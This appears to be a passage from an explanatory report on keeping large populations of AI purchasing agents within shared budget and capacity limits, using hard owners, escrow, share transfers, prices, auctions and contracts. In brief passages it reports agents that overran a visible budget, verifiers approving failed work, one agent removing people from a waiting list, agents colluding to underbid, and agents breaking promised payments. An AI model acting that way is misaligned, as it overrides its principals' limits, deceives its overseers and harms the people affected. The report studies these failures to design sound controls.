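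This is a very small sample, with five runs per row, one task and one model. The software that refuses excess commands is designed so that it cannot let the 21st through, so the small sample matters little there. The result for the teams that saw the live count is less certain, because four overruns in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 28% and 99%.

The budget proposition does not explain those four overruns either, because its proof concerns agents that cannot see the total, and these agents could. Two agents acting at the same moment might push a team of three a command or two over the limit, but hardly nine. More probably, each agent saw that the budget was spent and still judged its next command worth running. This failure to obey a limit is a separate reason to put the limit outside the agents. Training may reduce such failures but does not seem to remove the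 need for a hard stop. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), whose agents learned to adapt to whatever budget they had, concludes that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

Putting another agent in charge is not a substitute. The overspending teams already had a Verifier. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Verifiers that reached a verdict approved 49% of the 1,083 submissions that an automatic grader had failed, or 22% if missing verdicts count as rejections.

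### Keeping to a budget and spending it well

Giving a budget an owner can prevent overspending, but it does not ensure that the budget is used sensibly. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave single models six problems at once under one shared budget, measured in words of output or, when the models could use tools, in actions. Software enforced the budget, which was either 20% or 80% of what the model would naturally use. The researchers also ran each problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget.

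That division beat the model's own choices in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, and matched them in the other. On programming problems with tools and the tighter budget, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 2.24 problems out of six, while the best division would have solved 3.56. With tools and the tighter budget, four of the six models missed solvable problems most often because they had used up the budget on other problems. Without tools, accuracy was lower on the sixth problem than on the first in every comparison, although the problems were in random order.

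The comparison is harsh on the models, since the best division depends on results that no one has in advance. All six models also have successors by now. But in these tests a single agent could see every problem and its whole budget, so its task was easier than the one any of the company's agents will face. If the owner's only limit were to refuse purchases after the first million dollars, and the agents spent twice as fast as planned, the money would be gone by noon, and an urgent order at two o'clock would fail because of trivial ones placed at ten.

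### Limits that nobody wrote down

An owner protects only the limits that somebody has stated. Bailis and colleagues warn that their method guards only against violations of the invariants it receives. In Heng's example, a manager cuts a $10,000 budget to $5,000 but nobody updates the system. The agents' records all agree and every check passes, but the team overspends. The agent that removed strangers from a Pilates waiting list also broke no limit that its user had written down.

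Even capable agents often fail to fill gaps in their instructions with common sense. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with unstated conditions, such as a privacy concern that the model could have discovered by looking around. The best model handled 48.3% of them. Newer models probably do better, but with 20 million deals a day, the company would need them to do far better.

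Two precautions help against harms nobody has foreseen. The supervisor can permit only listed kinds of action, which blocks anything nobody thought of, such as cancelling another customer's booking. This also blocks harmless new actions. The supervisor can also set broad caps, since many kinds of harm need volume. A daily cap of $1 million limits the damage from a new kind of swindle, but not from harms that involve little money.

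Agents can also meet a stated limit without serving its purpose. If a company wants to survive the loss of a supplier, its agents may divide their orders among four suppliers that all buy from the same factory. It seems better to use a model's judgement to find such gaps and to let the written limits decide which deals go through. Critics of written limits would rather have a model judge each deal by its intent, because they think agents under pressure to save money will inevitably find whatever the wording leaves open. But such judgement is unreliable in the ways just described, and a person who wants to know why a deal went through gets an interpretation instead of a number.

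To do this, the supervisor could use King's levels, recording the purpose as a higher rule ("no single failure may stop our supply") and the 25% figure as a lower rule that serves it. Statements of the form "A counts as B in context C" connect the two. For instance, suppliers with a common factory count as one supplier, though a person still has to find out that they share a factory. When a case shows that the lower rules permit something the higher one forbids, King's method searches for the smallest changes that would repair the lower rules while staying as close as possible to what the designers meant.

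Amending a limit creates work for its owner as well, because a new rule may depend on facts that the owner doesn't record. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects whose rules changed two or three times, for example to require special approval for hazardous goods. Software that kept the old rules accepted 3,961 invalid purchases. Software with the new rules and only the old data accepted none but blocked 2,618 valid ones. In 50 of the projects, the last change was a purchasing freeze that no data field recorded. Software that checked whether its data were sufficient reported all 50 as unresolved, and no purchase in those projects was safe to approve until someone supplied the missing fact.

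## Dividing a shared limit among agents by shares and by prices

An owner that checks every purchase can keep the company under its $1 million cap, but agents can't buy anything while the owner is down. A ten-minute failure would delay about 139,000 deals.

The company can give each agent a *share*, the part of the limit that the agent may use without asking anyone. Or it can let agents act alone by setting an *internal price*, a charge per unit of a scarce resource, and raising or lowering it until total demand fits the limit. The company fixes the quantities if it uses shares, but the agents choose their own if it uses a price.

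### Reserving money before a negotiation

Databases have a similar problem when many transactions need to change the same number, such as a bank balance. The usual protection is a lock, which here would hold up every other purchase while one agent negotiated. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes an earlier system that avoided locks by checking the number at the start of a transaction and again at the end. It didn't guarantee that the money would still be available at the second check, so a purchasing agent could agree on a price with a supplier and then find that the money was gone.

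O'Neil's method borrows the idea of escrow from banking, where a bank sets part of a balance aside for a particular purpose. For a purchase it works like this:

1. Before it negotiates, the agent asks the owner to set aside the most it might spend.
2. The owner works out how low the balance could fall if every open reservation went through, and grants the request only if even that worst case is acceptable.
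3. The owner records the reservation next to the balance, so that it can restore both after a crash.
4. If the deal closes, the owner deducts what the agent spent and releases the rest. If the deal falls through, the owner releases everything.

Since the owner has already allowed for the worst case, the open deals can close or fail in any order. O'Neil's own example follows a warehouse that starts with 100 items:

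| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Buyer 1 reserves 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Buyer 2 asks for 50, provided that 20 remain: refused | 50 | 100 |
| Buyer 2 reserves 20, provided that 30 remain | 30 | 100 |
| Buyer 1 asks for 20 more: refused | 30 | 100 |
| A customer reserves room to return 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Buyer 1 completes | 30 | 80 |
| Buyer 2 cancels | 50 | 80 |
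| The customer completes the return | 80 | 80 |

The second refusal is needed because allowing buyer 1 another 20 items could leave as few as 10 in stock, and buyer 2 already has an assurance that 30 will remain.

This caution costs the purchasing company little. Suppose each agent reserves eight cents for a deal that ends up costing five, and each negotiation takes two minutes. At 231 deals a second, about 27,800 reservations are open at any moment, holding $2,200. About $830 of that will be released, so near the end of the day the owner may refuse deals that this money could have covered. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the cap. The company also has to give reservations an expiry time, because an agent that crashes mid-negotiation would otherwise tie up its money permanently.

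Each deal still takes two messages to the owner, and the agents still can't buy when the owner is down. But a reservation can cover more than one deal. An agent can reserve a dollar in the morning and make its 20 purchases without asking again. That dollar is the agent's share of the limit, and reserving it all at once cuts the owner's messages from 40 million a day to one or two million.

If the shares add up to no more than the cap and no agent spends more than its share, total spending cannot exceed the cap. But one agent may run out while another has money to spare, as with the two agents that shared a budget of 10.

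### Moving shares without breaking the cap

Suppose every agent gets a share of $1, but half of them need only $0.40 today and the other half need $1.60. Together they need exactly $1 million, so the company can afford everything. With fixed shares it will not buy everything:

| | 500,000 light agents | 500,000 heavy agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Spend with fixed shares of $1 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
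| Spend after transfers of $0.60 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

Fixed shares leave $300,000 with light agents that have no use for it, while heavy agents forgo $300,000 of purchases. This can be fixed if each light agent passes $0.60 to a heavy one, but the transfer is risky because the two agents may briefly disagree about who holds the money.

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994), in *The Demarcation Protocol*, solved this for databases in two places. One of their examples is a pair of air bases that must keep at least 100 planes between them. If each base has 80 planes and agrees never to go below 50, each can send away 30 without consulting the other. They compare these limits to lines drawn in the sand, and their protocol allows the bases to redraw them. For a spending cap the steps are:

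1. The heavy agent asks the light agent for $0.60.
2. The light agent checks that it can spare the money. It must refuse to go below what it has already spent, and it may refuse for any other reason.
3. The light agent lowers its own share from $1.00 to $0.40 and stores the new figure safely.
4. Only then does it send the heavy agent a message that $0.60 is available.
5. The heavy agent raises its share from $1.00 to $1.60.

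Between steps 3 and 5 the two shares add up to $1.40, less than the $2.00 they started with. If the heavy agent raised its share first, they would add up to $2.60 until the light agent lowered its own, and the two agents could spend all of it while each stayed within its share. If all 500,000 pairs did this at once, the company could overspend by $300,000.

The limit always holds because of the order of the steps. Each increase matches an earlier decrease of the same size, so the sum of the shares can never exceed its starting value. If the message in step 4 gets lost, no agent holds the $0.60 and the company loses the use of it, but the limit still holds. Several transfers can arrive in any order because each message carries an amount to add rather than a new total. A message that arrives twice is more serious, since the receiver would raise its share twice, so the agents should number their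 transfers and ignore repeats.

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina separate this protocol from the *policy*, which decides when to ask for money and how much to give. One policy splits the unused money evenly. If two agents with shares of $1.00 have spent $0.30 and $0.90, they have $0.80 left between them, and an even split changes their shares to $0.70 and $1.30. A policy that uses old figures will divide the money badly, but it can't break the limit. This separation suits language models. A model can judge whose purchase is more urgent, where its mistakes reduce efficiency, while a few lines of ordinary code carry out the transfer.

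The protocol also saves time. Using assumed processing and messaging overheads, Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina calculated that two computers could complete 563 short transactions a second, compared with 308 if each transaction had to lock data on both. Even when every transaction first had to move a limit, they estimated a response time of 228 milliseconds instead of 340. The advantage shrank when transactions took longer.

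In a population of a million, a heavy agent would have trouble finding a light one. It is easier for the owner of the cap to keep a pool that light agents return money to and heavy agents draw from. As before, the giver lowers its share before the pool grows. In the example this takes a million messages a day, or about 12 a second, which the owner can easily handle. When the pool is empty, agents should wait before they ask again, or their failed requests will overload it.

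The pool doesn't show early in the day which agents will need less than their share. If an agent gives back its $0.60 at the end of the day, it is too late for other agents to use it. The company can ask agents at noon to return what they don't expect to need, or hand out shares in instalments, but both depend on forecasts that may be wrong.

### Passing a budget down to sub-agents

Agents often create other agents to do part of their work, so shares have to pass down a hierarchy. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which two of four research agents, working without a budget, kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan propose that every agent work under a contract that states its task, tools, time limit, conditions for success, and how much of each resource it may use. An agent may write contracts for sub-agents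 as long as their budgets total no more than its own.

This rule holds at every level, so the company doesn't need one component that tracks the whole tree. Ye and Tan let the parent divide its budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the sub-agents request. They advise the parent to keep 10–15% in reserve for surprises. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused budget is added to the reserve, which the other sub-agents can draw on.

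Each level added to the hierarchy increases the total held in reserve. Suppose the company places 1,000 coordinating agents above its buyers, each in charge of 1,000 buyers, and holds back 10% at both levels. Each coordinator gets $900 and each buyer $0.81, so $190,000 of the daily million starts out in reserves, or $277,500 if the company holds back 15%. If each coordinator has 500 light and 500 heavy buyers, the light ones return $205, which brings the coordinator's $90 reserve to $295. The heavy ones need another $395, leaving a shortfall of $100 per coordinator. Covering it uses up the company's entire top-level reserve and, as before, the light buyers must finish early enough for the heavy ones to use the money they return.

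In one experiment, Ye and Tan gave a chain of three agents 50 research topics, with budgets measured in tokens, the units in which language models process text. The budgets given to sub-agents never added up to more than the parent's, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, or 40% too many, before the software stopped it. The software can count the exact number of tokens in a model call only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not the current one.

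The escrow method closes that gap if the agent reserves the most a call could cost, which it can do by capping the length of the answer. Purchases are easier because the agent knows the price before it commits.

Tight budgets may also reduce quality. In another experiment, on 70 programming problems, agents under contract used 90% fewer tokens on average and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for agents without limits. Ye and Tan could not distinguish that difference from chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

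### Deriving a price from a limit

Dividing a limit into shares requires somebody to guess what each agent needs. Setting a price avoids the guess, because agents that value the resource more will buy more of it. The right price for a given limit can also be calculated.

Take the company's shared computing capacity, *C* = 600,000 units a day. If agent *i* uses *x*ᵢ units, the work it does with them is worth *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) dollars, and each further unit adds less than the one before. The company wants the largest total value that fits the capacity:

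maximise the sum of *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), subject to the sum of *x*ᵢ ≤ *C*

The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a charge *p* for every unit above it, called the multiplier on the limit:

sum of *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *p* × (sum of *x*ᵢ − *C*) = sum of [*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *p* *x*ᵢ] + *p* *C*

Each bracket on the right-hand side contains only one agent's usage, so for a given *p* each agent can solve its own part of the problem by buying units until the next one is worth less than *p*. The company only has to find the *p* at which the purchases add up to *C*.

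The resulting division has the highest total value possible within the capacity. At price *p* each agent has chosen the quantity that gives it the most value after payment, so no other division has a higher total value minus total payment. Any other division within the capacity uses no more units, so its total payment is no larger, and its total value can't be larger either.

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, built on this idea to share the capacity of networks. In the simplest case an agent's value is *w* log *x*, so that every doubling of its usage is worth the same amount. The next unit is then worth *w*/*x*, and the agent buys until *w*/*x* = *p*, or

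*x* = *w* / *p*

The weight *w* is what the agent is willing to spend per day, since its usage times the price always equals *w*. If the weights of the company's million agents sum to $300,000, total demand is 300,000 / *p*. Demand equals the shared limit of 600,000 units when the price is $0.50, and an agent with the average weight of $0.30 then buys 0.6 units.

When all the weights double, the price rises to $1.00 and each agent gets the same amount as before, because capacity hasn't changed. If only half the agents double their weights, the weights add up to $450,000 and the price is $0.75. An average agent in the busy half then gets 0.8 units and one in the other half gets 0.4, without anyone having to find out which agents are busy.

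The gain over equal shares can be large. Suppose half the agents have a weight of $0.10 and half have a weight of $0.50. The price is again $0.50, so each agent in the first group buys 0.2 units and each in the second buys 1.0. By the formula *w* log *x*, this division is worth about $73,000 a day more than giving every agent 0.6.

The multiplier also gives the supervisor the value of one more unit of capacity, which no system of shares does. If that value is $0.50, the company should buy extra capacity at $0.40 but not at $0.60. An agent that needs several scarce resources, such as processors and storage, pays the sum of their prices, and each price can be set without information about the other resources.

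### Overshoot, delay and oscillation

The company doesn't know the agents' weights, so it has to find the price by trial. The usual rule raises the price when demand exceeds capacity and lowers it when demand falls short:

new price = old price + step × (demand − capacity), but never below zero

Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, notes that economists have long described markets this way, with prices following excess demand. The rule uses only the total demand. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, developed a version for computer networks in which the links set the prices, and they allowed feedback delays to differ between users and change over time.

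The size of the step matters a great deal. The table shows the price after all the weights double at once, which should move it from $0.50 to $1.00. The small step adds $0.50 for every million units a day of excess demand, and the large one adds $2.00. In the "late" rows, the agents respond to the previous round's price.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
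| Small step, prompt | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Small step, late | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Large step, prompt | 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large step, late | 0.50 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 2.41 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The large step is better when feedback is prompt, since the price overshoots once and then settles. When feedback is late, the agents react sensibly to outdated information, and the price never settles. It swings between about $0.46 and $2.90 every seven rounds, and at its lowest the agents demand 1.3 million units, more than twice what exists.

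Kelly gives a condition that prevents this for a closely related rule, in which the price changes by a percentage. For agents that demand *w*/*p*, the price returns to balance after a small disturbance if

speed of adjustment × average delay < π/2, or about 1.57

The speed is the percentage by which the price changes per minute, divided by the percentage by which demand differs from capacity. If agents take five minutes to react, the speed must stay below 0.31, so when demand exceeds capacity by 10%, the price may rise by at most 3.1% a minute. If they take ten minutes, the limit is half as high. At the edge of stability, each full price swing lasts four times the delay, so a supervisor who sees the price rise and fall every 20 minutes can suspect a delay of about five minutes. The limit applies only to small disturbances, and the company should keep the speed well below it.

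### Why a price is not a hard limit

Even when the price settles at the right value, the agents exceed the limit before it does. In the first row of the table, demand stays above capacity in every round. If the company queues the extra requests, the queue remains after the price settles. Yin and Low (2001), in *Convergence of REM Flow Control at a Single Link*, found that the basic rule converges but can leave large backlogs.

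The price and the queue both accumulate the same excess, so the update rule determines the size of the backlog. With the small step, the price rises by $0.50 only after an excess of a million units a day has lasted for one round, or a smaller excess has lasted longer. If rounds last a minute, the backlog is 694 units, which the computers take 100 seconds to work off. The large step leaves a quarter as much but risks oscillation. To remove the backlog, Yin and Low include it in the update rule, so that the price keeps rising until the queue is gone.

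Another remedy is to aim below the true capacity. A target of 570,000 units would leave 5% of capacity free for fluctuations, and the company's price would settle at about $0.53.

Neither remedy works for money, which has no queue. Suppose the agents are on course to spend exactly their daily cap of $1 million, their demand doubles at eleven at night, and the price responds an hour later. The company ends the day $41,667 over its cap, and raising the price afterward can't recover the money. To make the limit hard, some component has to refuse purchases that would exceed it.

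### When agents try to influence the price

The derivation assumes that agents take the price as given. One agent in a million has almost no effect on it, but agents that run on the same model may all change their behaviour together and move the price. Agents also gain by overstating their needs if stating a large *w* is free, so they have to pay what they bid.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents built on Google's Gemini Pro in a version of Kelly's scheme. Each agent bids a sum, the price is the total of the bids divided by the capacity, and each agent receives capacity in proportion to what it pays. In theory, agents that anticipate their effect on the price can lose up to a quarter of the achievable value. Two agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled on the selfish outcome, bidding 0.5 each. When the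 instructions explained that both would gain by bidding less, one agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2, and over repeated runs they approached the best result for both.

Underbidding harms a company that owns both agents, even though each ends up with about the same share of the capacity as before, because the price no longer reflects what capacity is worth. If the company's agents all bid a fifth of what capacity is worth to them, the price falls from $0.50 to $0.10, and the supervisor turns down extra capacity at $0.40 that would have paid for itself. If an outsider sells the capacity, the same conduct is collusion between buyers.

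The instructions in this experiment nearly spelled out the strategy, so it shows that agents can keep prices low together but gives little evidence about whether they would do so unprompted. Yao and colleagues also found that larger groups failed to keep prices low when the agents saw only the combined bids. A company should therefore publish the price and keep individual bids private. It can also pay its agents in credits that they can save for a busier day but can spend only on capacity, which removes the reason to underbid for profit. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) add in *Virtual Agent Economies* that if agents had a separate currency, trouble in their market would spread less easily to the rest of the economy.

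### Three systems that already work this way

The internet is the largest case. In 1988 Van Jacobson designed a method for controlling how fast computers transmit over TCP, the internet's main protocol for sending data. The sender increases the amount of data in transit by about one packet per round trip. When a packet is lost, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the amount. REF's *Design and optimization of communication networks*, a case study from the British assessment of university research, describes how Jacobson's invention first led Kelly to treat such algorithms as ways of solving one large optimisation problem. In this interpretation the loss rate is the price. Most computers now use successors to Jacobson's method, which still adjust the sending speed in response to signs of congestion.

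By 2003 this arrangement was coordinating tens of millions of endpoints and links. No sender knows how many others share its route, and by Kelly's count less than 1% of the TCP code in Linux handles the adjustment. By his formula, a sender that loses 1% of its packets has about 14 in transit at a time, and one that loses 0.01% has about 141. The loss rate acts as the price, so a price 100 times lower makes a sender ten times as fast.

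Three weaknesses of this scheme also matter for agents. A sender whose round trips take twice as long gets half the speed at the same loss rate, so an agent that receives information late gets a smaller share. The network signals overload by dropping some packets, which is acceptable because the sender can resend them. The scheme also relies on the endpoints to cooperate, since a program that ignores the signals takes capacity from those that follow them. A company can set the rules for its own agents, but charging a price in an open population requires someone to collect it.

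Online advertising platforms pace an advertiser's spending with a factor that acts as a price on the budget. The advertiser sets a daily budget, and the platform enters its advertisements in a very large number of small auctions. Bidding the full value every time might use up the budget by mid-morning, so the platform multiplies every bid by a factor below one. It lowers the factor when spending runs ahead of plan and raises it when spending falls behind. Google lets a campaign spend up to twice its average daily budget on a busy day, but sets a hard monthly limit of 30.4 times that average. An advertiser with a budget of $100 a day may therefore pay $200 on one day, but no more than $3,040 in the month.

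In 2006 and 2007 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried the same idea with electricity in 112 homes on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State. Residents told their thermostats how much comfort they would give up to save money, and equipment in the homes responded automatically to the price of power, which changed every five minutes for some households. The laboratory reported average savings of about 10% on electricity bills and a reduction in peak demand of about 15%. The residents did roughly what the company's supervisor has to do: they stated a preference once and left the individual decisions to software. But the trial covered very few homes, and houses cool slowly enough that a heater can wait for a lower price.

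### Choosing between shares and prices

The choice between shares and prices depends mainly on whether the agents can exceed the limit temporarily. If the excess can wait in a queue, or if someone can cancel it within the reversibility window, a price is enough, provided that it takes effect before the window closes. With the small step and prompt feedback, the price in the table came within 2% of its target in seven rounds. That is fast enough if rounds last a minute and agents can cancel orders for an hour. If each purchase is final, the company needs shares or reservations.

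The choice of method also depends on how well the company can predict what each agent will need. When needs are steady, fixed shares leave little money unused and take almost no work to run. When needs vary but the agents know them early, transfers through a pool free most of the unused money. When nobody knows the needs in advance and an overrun would do lasting damage, the company should use both methods, with a price to steer demand and an owner that refuses any request that would still exceed the limit.

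A third consideration is how many agents use the resource. If the $250,000 limit on spending with any one supplier were divided equally, each agent would get 25 cents, and most would never buy from that supplier. Almost all of the allowance would go unused, so each purchase should draw directly on the shared limit.

| Limit | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, $1 million a day | Shares and a pool | Each agent starts with $0.90; the remaining $100,000 and all returned money go to agents that run short |
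| Computing capacity, 600,000 units a day | Price and refusal | The price aims at 570,000 units; the owner queues or refuses anything above 600,000 |
| One supplier, $250,000 a day | Reservations, with a price near the limit | Agents reserve each purchase with the supplier's owner, and a surcharge applies once the supplier's total passes $200,000 |

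## Choosing how agents negotiate with one another

Shares and prices determine how much of a scarce resource each agent may use, but agents have to work out other matters among themselves, such as which of them will order the bolts this week or whether a supplier will accept later payment in return for earlier delivery. The supervisor's engineers choose the negotiation procedure. That choice affects how many messages the agents send, what an agent can gain by lying, and which system-wide limits hold without further checks.

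### The contract net

The simplest way to hand out work is to ask who can do it. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set this out as a procedure for networks of computers working on one problem:

1. An agent with a task, the *manager*, announces it. The announcement gives a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. Agents that meet the conditions compare the announcements they have received and bid on the tasks that suit them best.
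3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task. It need not wait for the deadline if a good enough bid arrives early.
4. The winner, the *contractor*, does the work and reports back, and the manager processes the result.

In Smith's example, processors mapping vehicle traffic needed data from sensors scattered over a large area. Each processor announced the job, each sensor bid to the nearest processor, and the processors then chose sensors that together covered the area. A contractor may also split its task and announce the pieces, becoming the manager for them.

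The manager only needs to know which agents might be suitable, or how to describe them. Announcing one purchasing task to the whole population takes about a million messages, while announcing it to ten likely agents takes at most 22: ten announcements, ten bids, an award and a report.

Smith's computers were parts of one system and had no reason to deceive each other. The company's agents might have a reason if the company scored each of them on the work it won, because an agent could then promise a low cost and report a higher one afterwards. Scoring agents on the result for the whole company removes most of this motive, and a record of promised and actual costs exposes agents that still underbid. The contract net prevents two agents from doing the same job because the manager awards each task once. It can't keep total spending under a cap, because no manager knows what the others have awarded.

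### Auctions

An auction replaces the manager's judgement with a fixed rule. In the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents want the same slot on a server, which is worth 10 cents to the first, 8 to the second and 3 to the third. If each bids what the slot is worth to it, the first agent wins and pays 8 cents. It can't do better by lying, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bid 7, it would lose a slot worth 10 cents that it could have had for 8. Bidding 12 would change the result only if another agent bid between 10 and 12, and then the first agent would pay more than the slot is worth to it.

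Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions extend the idea to several goods by charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. In this example, that is the 8 cents the second agent loses. Each bidder needs to know only what the goods are worth to itself. An auctioneer can also enforce a limit on a total by never selling more than that amount, so the owner of the limit on computing capacity could run such an auction.

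The guarantee covers only agents that act alone. If the second agent agrees to stay out, the first pays 3 cents instead of 8. A language model also may not bid honestly even when honesty is its best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, though it was usually close, and the item still always went to the bidder that valued it most. Small errors matter only when two bidders' values are nearly equal. The company can avoid them by having ordinary code submit the value the model recorded, but the model still has to get that value right.

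### An auction without an auctioneer

An auctioneer can fail, and DARPA's DICE programme is meant to produce collectives that survive the loss of any one component. Its call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (DARPA Information Processing Techniques Office, 2026), sketches an auction without an auctioneer. A person gives a mission to whichever agents they can reach. Each agent that receives it can forward it unchanged, bid for part of it and broadcast the rest, or volunteer for all of it.

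Suppose the purchasing company's supervisor wants 5,000 air filters at a warehouse by Friday, for at most $300.

1. Agent A has no dealings with filters or freight, so it forwards the mission to its neighbours.
2. Agent B can buy 3,000 filters for $120. It bids for that part and broadcasts the rest, which is 2,000 filters and the delivery.
3. Agent C bids $90 for the 2,000 filters and broadcasts the delivery.
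4. Agent D can deliver everything for $60. Since nothing else remains, it volunteers for the whole of what it received.
5. Meanwhile agent E bids $230 for all 5,000 filters. With D's delivery, that plan costs $290, while the plan of B, C and D costs $270.
6. The agents compare the plans and settle on the cheaper one.
7. If C's supplier cancels, the agents auction only the 2,000 filters again, for up to $120. B and D carry on as before.

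The last step is the main advantage of this approach, because the repair involves only the agents that can supply filters. A central planner would have to learn of the failure and might have to revise the whole plan.

Step 6 is the difficult one because the agents must all agree on which bids exist and which plan won. DARPA's office leaves the method of reaching agreement open, warns that a naive version would need several rounds of messages, and gives the auction only as an example that proposals should go beyond. Agents can also cheat. If D knows the cap and the other bids, and is the only agent that can arrange delivery, it can ask for $90 instead of $60 and still win. Sealed bids and an undisclosed cap would make that riskier for D. The auction keeps this one mission under $300, but B and C may unknowingly be buying from the same supplier, so each must still reserve its purchase with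 the owner of that supplier's limit.

### Direct bargaining

Auctions work best when the only open questions are who gets something and for how much. Two agents that have several terms to settle can do better by bargaining, because they may value the terms differently. Suppose delivery on Monday instead of Friday is worth $5 to a buyer and costs the supplier $1, and payment after ten days instead of thirty is worth $4 to the supplier and costs the buyer $1. If they trade these concessions, the buyer gains $4 and the supplier $3. To find the trade, each has to reveal something about its priorities, and the other side can exploit what it learns, for example by raising the price for a buyer that admits to needing the goods by Monday.

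Bargaining theory gives a standard for judging the outcome. John Nash argued in 1950, from a few axioms, that two rational parties should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same answer in 1982 by modelling the bargaining process itself. The parties take turns to make offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a factor δ below 1. When both are equally patient, the first to propose gets a share of 1/(1 + δ), and the other accepts the first offer. That share is 52.6% when δ = 0.9 and approaches one half as δ approaches 1.

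The agreement is immediate because the parties lose by waiting. Software agents lose almost nothing by exchanging offers for hours, so the company has to impose a deadline. In a simulated freight market, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, 2026) gave each pair of agents twelve turns to reach a deal before the negotiation ended without one.

### What no procedure can achieve

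Even perfectly rational agents will sometimes walk away from a deal that would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for its worth to the other. The two values are independent, each varies continuously over some range, and the ranges overlap. No procedure can then have all four of these properties:

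- Honesty is each side's best strategy if the other side is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem covers every kind of haggling, because any bargaining game has an equivalent in which both sides report their values to a broker who plays their strategies for them. If someone had a reason to lie to the broker, they would have had the same reason to change their strategy in the original game.

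The loss is easy to calculate when both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $1. The best possible procedure then trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 cents. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose 16% of the possible gains. They can do this well by naming prices at the same moment and splitting the difference if the buyer's is higher. Under this procedure, sellers often ask for more than their value and buyers often offer less. A seller with a value of 50 cents asks for 58, a buyer with a value of 70 cents offers 55, and a deal worth 20 cents falls through. To save all such deals, an outsider would have to add an average of 17 cents per negotiation, which equals the average gain per negotiation from making every worthwhile trade.

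A company that buys from outsiders therefore shouldn't expect better agents to prevent every breakdown. The theorem matters much less inside the company, because the company can choose not to let its own agents keep their values private. A small program can then read two agents' values and assign the object to the one that needs it more.

A price fixed from outside also avoids the problem, but some worthwhile trades fail because the price suits only one side. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility disappears for a single item if the price is given and efficiency requires only the trades that both sides accept at that price. It returns with several units or several kinds of goods. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is at most half the possible gains when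 the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the dollar example, a fixed price of 50 cents captures 75% of the gains and the best haggling captures 84%. For a five-cent purchase, the difference is unlikely to cover the cost of the extra messages.

### Contracts that software enforces

An agreement about future actions is of little use if either side can ignore it later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) measures how much enforcement helps, using a game in which two players cross a small board and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square. The players start with mostly different colours, so they often need each other's chips. They can promise to pay for one another's later moves. Six models each played against a copy of themselves. Players failed to deliver 32% of the promised payments, because they chose not to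 or had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the open model Qwen-3-30B.

In one version, the players first negotiated which squares each would pay for. A separate model turned the agreement into a structured list, both players confirmed the list, and the game made the payments automatically. The players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose by 68%, and the other player did no worse.

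The form of the contract mattered as much as having one. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language and a model interpreted it at every move. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with this version, 61% without a contract and 79% with the structured contract. The terms were about equally generous in both versions, but players with the ordinary-language contract tended to assume that it covered them and stopped making the further trades they needed. The boards were small and the models have since been surpassed, so the size of these effects may not hold in other settings.

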